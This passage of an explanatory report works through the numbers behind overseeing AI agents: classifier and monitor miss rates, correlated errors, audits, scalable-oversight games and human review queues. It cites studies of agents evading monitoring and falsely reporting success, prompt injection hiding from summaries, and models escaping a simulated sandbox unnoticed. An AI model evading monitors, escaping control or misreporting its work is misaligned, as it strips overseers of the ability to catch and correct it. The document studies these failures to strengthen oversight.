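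An overseer who doesn't know how fast errors grow needs still more information. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2018) derives the minimum for a class of controllers that know the growth factor *a* only within a range. If *a* is exactly 3, the formula gives 1.58 bits per step. If *a* could be anywhere from 2.65 to 3.35, the minimum is 1.88 bits, more than the 1.74 that a known value of 3.35 would require. If the uncertainty is 1 or more in either direction, no data rate is enough for these controllers. This result is a better argument for studying an agent's behaviour than the good regulator theorem, because it measures how much more information an overseer needs without that knowledge.

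### Why reliability matters as well as rate

Sahai and Mitter show that a channel can carry unlimited detail and still be too unreliable for control. Suppose the same error grows by half each hour, and an hourly report gives its exact size but goes missing half the time. Whenever a report arrives, the supervisor removes the error entirely. Each hour added to a gap between reports halves the probability of a gap that long and multiplies the error by 1.5. The gap's contribution to the average error is therefore multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so long gaps add little and the average stays bounded. For the average squared error, the factor is 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125, so longer gaps contribute more and the average grows without limit.

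The right measure depends on how the harm grows with the size of the error. If a $20,000 error is ten times as bad for the shop as a $2,000 one, the average error may be a reasonable guide. If a $20,000 error could bankrupt the shop, the squared error is closer to what matters, and this channel is inadequate.

Sahai and Mitter call the property that a channel needs anytime reliability, which means that the probability that the receiver is still wrong about information more than d steps old falls exponentially as d grows. If the error grows by a factor of a each step, this probability must fall by a factor of a per step to keep the average error bounded, and by a factor of a² to keep the squared error bounded. When half the reports are lost at random, it falls by a factor of 2 per step. If the error grows 1.5-fold an hour, that is enough to bound the average error but not the squared error,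 which requires a factor of 2.25. If the agent runs twice as fast, the error grows 2.25-fold an hour, and even the average error grows without limit. A supervisor who skips half the reports at random could therefore be adequate for the slower agent but not for the faster one.

### From one agent to a fleet

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply Ashby's law to companies that run many agents. They require that, at the busiest moment,

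human variety × engineered gain ≥ agent variety

Engineered gain is the factor by which tools such as automatic triage, summaries and the routing of exceptions to staff extend what people can oversee. It is unrelated to loop gain. Telukunta and colleagues say companies should treat any shortfall in oversight as a reason not to deploy.

They argue that the required gain rises with the size of the fleet. Agents can affect one another through shared memory and tools, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Twenty copies of the refund agent form 190 pairs, and 200 copies form 19,900. If a company makes it easier to launch agents without improving oversight, the agents therefore become harder to oversee.

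Telukunta and colleagues also define a cascade factor k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, and set a design target of k below 1 under the worst load. When k is below 1, one failure leads to an average of 1 / (1 − k) failures in total, counting the first, which is two for k = 0.5 and ten for k = 0.9. If k is above 1, a cascade may still end by chance, but otherwise it grows until there are no more agents to affect.

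Adding copies can push k past the threshold, even if each copy stays equally reliable. Suppose each copy of the refund agent has a 3% chance of adopting an error that another copy writes into the shared notes. With 20 copies, k is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57, and one error leads to about 2.3 errors in total, including the first. With 40 copies, k is 0.03 × 39 = 1.17.

### Which variety counts

Telukunta and colleagues conclude from the variety inequality that unaided human oversight of agents fails mathematically. The conclusion depends on counting all the agents' behaviour. A refund agent can word an apology in millions of ways, nearly all harmless. In Ashby's law, only disturbances that call for different responses count, so the relevant quantity is the variety in harmful outcomes. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of that variety for a deployed fleet of agents.

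The framework also gives the condition in bits, as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O). Here H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains once we know what the oversight system did. The right-hand side is the information the two share, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets this version of the condition, even one who does nothing.

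A rough calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose one refund in ten is wrong, in one of four equally likely ways that each need a different remedy, and that errors occur independently. Specifying the right remedy, or that none is needed, takes an average of 0.67 bits per refund, or 134 bits a minute at 200 refunds a minute. If only one refund in 1,000 is wrong, this falls by a factor of 50 to 2.7 bits a minute at the same volume, even though the agent's behaviour may look just as varied.

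Errors with a common cause reduce the variety further. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case, based on documented kinds of failure, in which one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in shared memory. Other agents then lock accounts and quarantine devices, and staff receive thousands of plausible tickets. The tickets vary enormously, but they all stem from one error, and correcting that record would stop new lockouts.

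These bit counts are a minimum for the supervisor's decisions and leave out the work of reaching them. To decide whether a single refund is wrong, someone may have to read the complaint, the order history and the policy. So human oversight can still fail at high volume because there is too much to read and investigate, which the inequality doesn't measure.

### Amplifying the overseer or narrowing the agent

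One remedy is to raise the engineered gain. Grouping the thousands of tickets by cause would do this well, since it removes repetition and keeps the information staff need. Other tools raise the gain by making decisions themselves. Ashby compared amplifying regulation to using a crane, where the driver moves a lever and the engine does the lifting. If a program selects ten of 10,000 refunds for a supervisor to review, the program has already decided on the other 9,990. The gain appears to be 1,000-fold, but the supervisor does not see the refunds the program wrongly passed.

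Summaries have a similar weakness, because the supervisor can't respond to a detail that the summary omits. They can also hide an attack. In another scenario from Telukunta and colleagues, hidden instructions in a document take over a purchasing agent, and the summaries that reach human reviewers conceal the manipulation.

The other remedy is to narrow what the agent can do. Telukunta and colleagues list several controls, including minimal tool permissions, spending caps and restrictions on who can write to shared memory. They want the caps enforced at the gateway that the agent's requests pass through, instead of in its instructions. They also recommend dividing a fleet into isolated cells. Splitting 200 agents into ten cells of 20 cuts the number of possible pairs of agents from 19,900 to 1,900. If the cells stay the same size, doubling the fleet only doubles the number of pairs. In the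 shared-notes example, k would stay at 0.57 however many cells the shop added.

Telukunta and colleagues also recommend using different underlying models for critical work, so that one weakness doesn't affect every agent. But mixing models increases the variety of faults the overseer must recognise, so a company that follows this advice may need a better-informed overseer.

Narrowing an agent's permissions works even when nobody is paying attention, and each new copy of the agent comes with the same limits. But it makes the agent less useful. An agent that can refund only the full price or nothing will never refund the wrong amount because of a misplaced decimal point, but it also can't offer $20 back for a scratched table. Narrowing is usually the better remedy for harms that a rule can describe in advance, such as a payment above a certain size. Permission settings can't determine whether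 a customer's complaint is honest, so the shop still needs a person or a program to read the complaint.

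## How accurate must automatic checks be when an agent acts more often?

A program that reads every complaint will still let some dishonest ones through. The expected number is a simple product:

expected misses = N × p × m

If an agent takes a hundred times as many actions and the same share of them are harmful, the automatic check's miss rate (the share of harmful actions it fails to catch) must fall to a hundredth of its old value to keep the number of misses constant. If the agent's reach also grows, so that each harmful action does ten times as much damage, the miss rate must fall by another factor of ten to keep the expected loss constant.

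For harms that a firm cannot afford even once, the chance of at least one miss matters more than the average. If misses occur independently, that chance is

1 − (1 − p × m)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N × p × m)

The chance of at least one miss is about 10% when the expected number of misses is 0.1, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The expected number has to cover every action over the agent's whole working life, so a check that looks safe over a day may be almost certain to fail within a year.

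### The classifier in Claude Code

The best-documented automatic check is the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In "auto mode", a classifier built on a language model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The first tier goes ahead without a check and covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions the user has permitted in advance. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

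The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before giving a verdict. Both stages see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve something it should block.

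| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, and it can clear them. This removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets through some actions that should have stayed blocked. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry only once, since it receives the reason for the block and can look for another way. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

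### A hundred times as many actions

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. This figure is an assumption, though a measured rate suggests it is not absurd. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success about as often. If each session had 200 actions and each affected session had one harmful action, 2% of sessions would correspond to 1 action in 10,000.

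| | 1,000 actions a day | 100,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1 every 10 days | 10 a day |
| Misses at 17% | 1 every 59 days | 1.7 a day |
| Chance of at least one miss in 30 days | 40% | Almost 100% |
| False blocks at 0.4% | 4 a day | 400 a day |

The classifier would need a miss rate of 0.17% to bring the busier agent back to one miss every 59 days, and a false block rate of 0.004% to keep false blocks at four a day. At its present error rates, it would block about 408 actions a day, only eight of them correctly.

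A classifier can miss fewer harmful actions by blocking more, but it soon blocks many harmless ones too. As a rough model, suppose it gives each action a risk score, and that the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width. If it blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones, the centres of the curves are 3.6 standard deviations apart. If Anthropic lowered the threshold until only 0.17% of harmful actions got through, the classifier would block about a quarter of the harmless ones, or 25,000 a day. To meet both targets, the curves would have to be 6.9 standard deviations apart. Changing the threshold doesn't move the curves, so the classifier would need better information or better judgment.

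### How well anyone knows the miss rate

The 17% rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, or 0.9 to 3 misses a day for the busier agent. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the 10,000 ordinary calls that Anthropic used to measure false blocks would contain about one harmful action. The 52 cases also leave out dangerous actions that no one noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

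A miss rate of 0.17% would be much harder to demonstrate. When a check catches all n harmful actions in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need to test the check on about 1,765 harmful actions without a miss, and collecting that many from ordinary traffic would take about 17.6 million actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers formal guarantees through conformal methods, which use known examples to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. These methods still need enough relevant examples, which developers lack for rare harms.

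Synthetic cases can fill the gap, but a perfect score on them may mean little. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario have much in common, and with only 72 independent cases the limit would rise to about 4%. Even with auto mode off, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

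Automatic checks are also limited by how many actions they cover. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped. The classifier checked only 160 of the 253 actions, because the other 36.8% were project edits in a tier that it does not check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their much harder workload and see no contradiction between the results.

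If a classifier sees a share c of the harmful actions, the miss rate of the whole system is

1 − c × (1 − m)

With c = 0.632 and m = 0.703, this gives 81%, which matches the measured result. A perfect classifier would still have missed 37% of harmful actions spread in this way. To reach a miss rate of 0.17%, the check would have to examine at least 99.83% of harmful actions, however accurate it was.

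### Error rates and costs of other checks

Anthropic's later tests suggest that auto mode has improved, although they use different cases. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. The safety company Apollo Research wrote synthetic attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

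OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can touch. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the check with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to a separate reviewing agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

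| Check | Test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, first results | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, strengthened | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Agent runs from a harder monitoring test | 3.9% |
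| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of hostile instructions | 0.7% |

The last figure depends on what counts as harmful. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%, though they judged most of the additional missed actions not serious enough to block. Even 0.7% is four times the rate required in the example.

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a third check, for the coding tool Cursor. They tested it on 6,122 labelled rows of data from their colleagues' work, plus synthetic cases for dangers too rare to appear there. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They publish no miss rate. They found that the same case could pass six runs and fail four, which usually meant that the policy or the instructions to the classifier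 were unclear.

Such checks vary widely in how much computing they need. Auto mode keeps the amount low by checking in two stages. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested a monitor that reasons about every action. Even in the best case, the monitor needed 4 to 8 times as much computing as the agent's own step. The ratio was 41 to 64 for agents that use only part of their network at a time, because their own steps need less computing. A single call took about 33 seconds, so checking 100,000 actions a day would keep about 38 calls running at all times, and an agent that waited for each verdict would be slow.

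In the same work, researchers tested a check that looks for warning signs in the agent's internal activity. It needs far less computing than the reasoning monitor, adding about a hundred-millionth to the agent's own. In a test where the researchers pressed agents to leave permissions out of their written reasoning, the rate of eventual violations was 0.45 with no check, 0.19 with the reasoning monitor and 0.22 with the internal-activity check. The internal-activity check requires access to the model's internals, which most firms that rent a model from a developer don't have.

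Spending more on a monitor does not reliably make it much more accurate. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared language models as monitors on 900 yes-or-no judgments about failures in 100 agent runs. GPT-4o-mini was right 94.9% of the time for $0.31. GPT-5.4 was right 96.4% of the time for $4.89, which is about 30% fewer errors at 16 times the price. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 96.2% for only $0.17. These figures measure overall accuracy, which can be high even when a monitor misses many failures, if most of the correct answers are "no failure". OpenAI found that an automatic code reviewer could catch a large share of known serious faults on a small budget, and that extra computing mainly reduced false alarms. When the budget was cut, the reviewer's performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

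### When a second check helps

If either of two checks can block an action, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it. Two independent checks that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9%, and four would miss 0.08%, which is better than the example requires. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it.

Checks often miss the same actions, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

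joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is zero if they are independent. The pair never misses more often than the better check would alone. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the pair misses 0.5% if the checks are independent. If the weaker check misses everything the better one misses, the pair misses 5% and the weaker check adds nothing.

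A simple model of the correlation assumes that 5% of harmful actions get past every check and that misses on the rest are independent. For two checks that each miss 17% of harmful actions, this gives ρ = 0.26. The table shows what happens at 100,000 actions a day as the firm adds checks, assuming that no two checks block the same harmless action.

| Number of checks | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate with a 5% shared blind spot | False blocks a day |
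|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 400 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 6.5% | 800 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 1,200 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 5.0% | 1,600 |

With the shared blind spot, the third and fourth checks prevent few misses but add as many false blocks as the second.

Correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of adding more judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language models that judged other systems' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By the standard formula, n judges with error correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to only 4.6. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because weaker judges that made the same mistakes could outvote it.

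Choosing a checker from a different developer may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims. By one method of reading the models' judgments, pairing different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others, so a firm may gain more from an accurate second checker than from one in a different model family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models shared errors with a different type of automatic judge, and that using the two in sequence brought only small gains.

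*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Newer checkers could therefore each have a lower miss rate, but combining them could help less.

People can also miss the dangerous commands that a classifier misses. In the study that produced Anthropic's 1,053 dangerous commands, each paid tester saw one of them among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

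A second check helps most when it uses different information. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Another model reading the same messages might well make the same mistake, but asking the user would settle it. Auto mode also has a separate probe that scans incoming material, which the action classifier is not given, for hostile instructions.

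Firms can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two checkers a claim and its opposite. If both checkers accept both statements, they must both be wrong about the same one. The shop could ask separately whether a refund follows the policy and whether it breaks the policy. This test finds only contradictions, so it misses a bad refund that both checkers consistently classify as following the policy.

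### What random audits can find

An audit of a random sample can show how often a check fails, if failures are common enough. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, auditors need to look at about 3 / f actions, where f is the share of actions with that fault. The table assumes that auditors look at 1,000 of the 100,000 actions each day and recognise every fault they see.

| Frequency of the fault | Audits needed | Time at 1,000 audits a day |
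|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 59,000 (harmful actions that the classifier misses) | 176,000 | 176 days |

By the end of those 176 days, the classifier would have missed about 300 harmful actions. A random audit would reveal a widespread misreading of the refund policy by the afternoon, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious actions before they do harm.

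AI auditors can check much larger samples, but their false alarms then become a problem. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on agent logs that people had already labelled. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases in which agents hid their abilities. If ten out of 100,000 actions were harmful, auditors with the same rates would raise about 5,000 false alarms and catch eight to ten of the harmful actions. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

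The estimate works by subtraction. If auditors flag a share F of the logs, catch a share c of the bad ones and raise false alarms on a share a of the good ones, the share that is bad is

(F − a) / (c − a)

With c = 80%, a = 5% and 6.5% of logs flagged, this gives an estimate of 2%. If the false alarm rate is really 6%, the estimate drops to 0.7%. The method therefore suits common faults but becomes unreliable when the fault is rarer than the uncertainty in the false alarm rate. Large audits are also expensive. Hall and Thompson report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated about 1,300 agent transcripts from a hacking incident.

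Auditors can find more failures by choosing which cases to review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success when they had failed. Simple detectors based on the words in an agent's log found 4 to 8 times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human review. The detectors did better on one set of tasks than on the other, so a firm would have to tune them to its own work. It should also keep part of its audit random, or it will miss the kinds of failure that its detectors overlook.

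### When the agent outgrows its overseer

The miss rate depends on the agent as well as the check, although the calculations so far treat it as a property of the check alone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt to measure how checking weakens as an agent becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to prevent or detect something that a "Houdini" tries to get away with, then used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

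They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once it had mastered the game. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success in four games closer to real oversight, when its general rating is 400 points below Houdini's.

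| Game | Guard's task | Who gains from greater capability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer in a group | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both, Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | The Guard | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because their altered programs were more likely to work, not because they were better at hiding a fault.

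The percentages already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which in turn checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when the game favours the Guard, but that a single step is best when the game strongly favours Houdini.

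None of these figures can serve as the miss rate of a deployed monitor, because the games are simple, the models behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to, and Chatbot Arena ratings measure capability imperfectly. The differences between the games are more informative. They suggest that some kinds of checking remain much more effective than others against a stronger agent.

Engels and colleagues also show how risk builds up when a firm relies on such oversight repeatedly. If each round fails with probability q, the chance that n rounds pass without a failure is (1 − q)^n. With q = 1%, that chance falls to one half after 69 rounds, or about 16 months at one round a week and ten weeks at one a day.

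In more recent work from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this research, gives figures for a test in which AISI asked models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of a newer model's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

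The newer model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, also refused to take part in 64% of its runs. Undetected escapes therefore occurred in about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). Refusals lower p and weaker detection raises m, so a firm that changes the model behind its agent has to measure both again, even if it keeps the same check.

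## How far can human review stretch as agents do more?

Many automatic checks send a case to a person when they can't settle it. But a person can read only so much in an hour, and an agent that does more also produces more to read. Once cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, either the backlog grows or the reviewers spend less time on each one.

### The review queue

Suppose one employee approves the shop's refunds, averaging two minutes each, or 30 an hour. If the agent sends 40 an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 80 requests are waiting, and the last will wait another 2 hours and 40 minutes for review.

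Waits become long well before this limit because requests arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't save a quiet ten minutes for a busy spell later. The standard queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and that most reviews are short but a few are long. It gives the average wait before a review begins as

wait = time per review × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up.

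| Requests per hour | Share of time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

When requests increase by 10%, from 27 to 29.7 an hour, the wait becomes eleven times as long. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still grow elevenfold.

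Sharing a queue shortens the wait for review. If ten reviewers take requests from one line and are each busy 90% of the time, a request waits about 80 seconds on average, compared with 18 minutes for a single reviewer who is equally busy. But the ten can still handle only 300 requests an hour. The shop's twenty agent copies issue 200 refunds a minute, so approving every refund would keep 400 people constantly busy. If only one refund in 100 needed approval, four people could match the average rate with no slack, and five would be busy 80% of the time.

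If the agent pays refunds before a reviewer checks them, the wait for review also delays stopping the agent. If the agent makes one bad $50 refund a minute, a wait of 3 hours and 18 minutes adds $9,900 to the loss.

### Agents that wait for people

An agent that stops until someone answers sends no new requests in the meantime, so the queue can't grow forever. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep at most six such agents fully occupied. Adding 19 more doesn't increase total output, because each of the 25 agents then gets its two minutes only once every 50 minutes, works for ten, and spends the other 40 waiting or getting its answer.

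At Anthropic, too, human attention is the bottleneck on what agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input. Some of that time may come from sessions that people left open while they did something else.

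The study combines employment records, usage logs, output measures, surveys and calendar data with 17 interviews. Agents' working hours first exceeded employees' in March 2026. By August the ratio was six to one, and *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives 19 to one for the research organisation. These ratios cover only agents that employees direct themselves. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, notes that counting fully autonomous agents would raise them.

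Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents write. They assumed 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
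| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer could not read all of the output even by reading for all 168 hours of the week. An engineer who spent all their working hours reading would get through about 9% of it. Much of the output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but checking code takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute.

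Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein reports 29% for the infrastructure group. Examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests and agents that review one another's output. One engineer complained that agents raise trivial requests with the same urgency as emergencies. That makes the queue harder to work through, because a reviewer who can't trust the urgency labels has to open every request to find the urgent ones.

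### How fast agents' work is growing

According to figures in the Korean summary, engineers at Anthropic each made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. Suppose an engineer in December 2025 spent ten hours a week reviewing 50 commits, or 12 minutes on each. With 5.1 times as many commits, the same ten hours would allow 2 minutes and 21 seconds for each.

The summary also reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is some evidence that quality has held up. However, people reverse only the faults they find, so less thorough review could also keep the rate low. And if the rate of faults per commit stays the same while commits rise fivefold, there will be five times as many faulty commits.

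Agent activity is growing outside Anthropic as well. Anthropic's economic researchers report that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. They also found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Single tasks are getting longer too. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with 50% success. The figure was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR puts public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. An agent may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a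 person would, and the reviewer then receives more than three working days' worth of decisions at once.

### What happens when each item gets less time

A reviewer with a growing backlog can always speed up, but is then less likely to spot the problem in each bad request. As a simple model, suppose that one refund request in ten is bad, and that a reviewer who looks at a bad one for t minutes spots the problem with probability 1 − e^(−t), as in a random search that takes one minute on average.

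| Requests per hour | Time for each | Bad requests | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 1 minute | 6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 12 seconds | 30 | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 seconds | 300 | 5.9 | 294 |

The reviewer never catches more than six bad requests an hour, however many arrive, so nearly all the additional ones get through. In practice, a reviewer would catch even fewer, because each review takes time to set up. If opening the case and finding the order takes 15 seconds, a reviewer with 12 seconds catches nothing.

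The model assumes constant attention, but experiments show that attention declines over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 images, that is 35 missed targets out of 500 in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second, so making targets 50 times rarer made misses only about 12 times rarer. When an agent becomes safer, the number of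 harmful actions its reviewer misses therefore falls by a smaller factor than the number it takes. Harmful agent actions may also be far rarer than one in 100, and the experiment did not test rates that low.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A person who approves an agent's refund is in much the same situation, because the agent has already proposed an amount.

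Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. An older experiment supports them. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple flight simulator while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. People noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability switched between high and low. The problem arose when people had other tasks to do at the same time, as someone who supervises several agents normally does.

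Warnings can lead to the same problem, known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 clinicians. The clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may also have differed in other ways.

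### An experiment on approval prompts

In the experiment closest to agent oversight, each of Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers had a dangerous command planted among their approval prompts. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment where nothing dangerous ever ran, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

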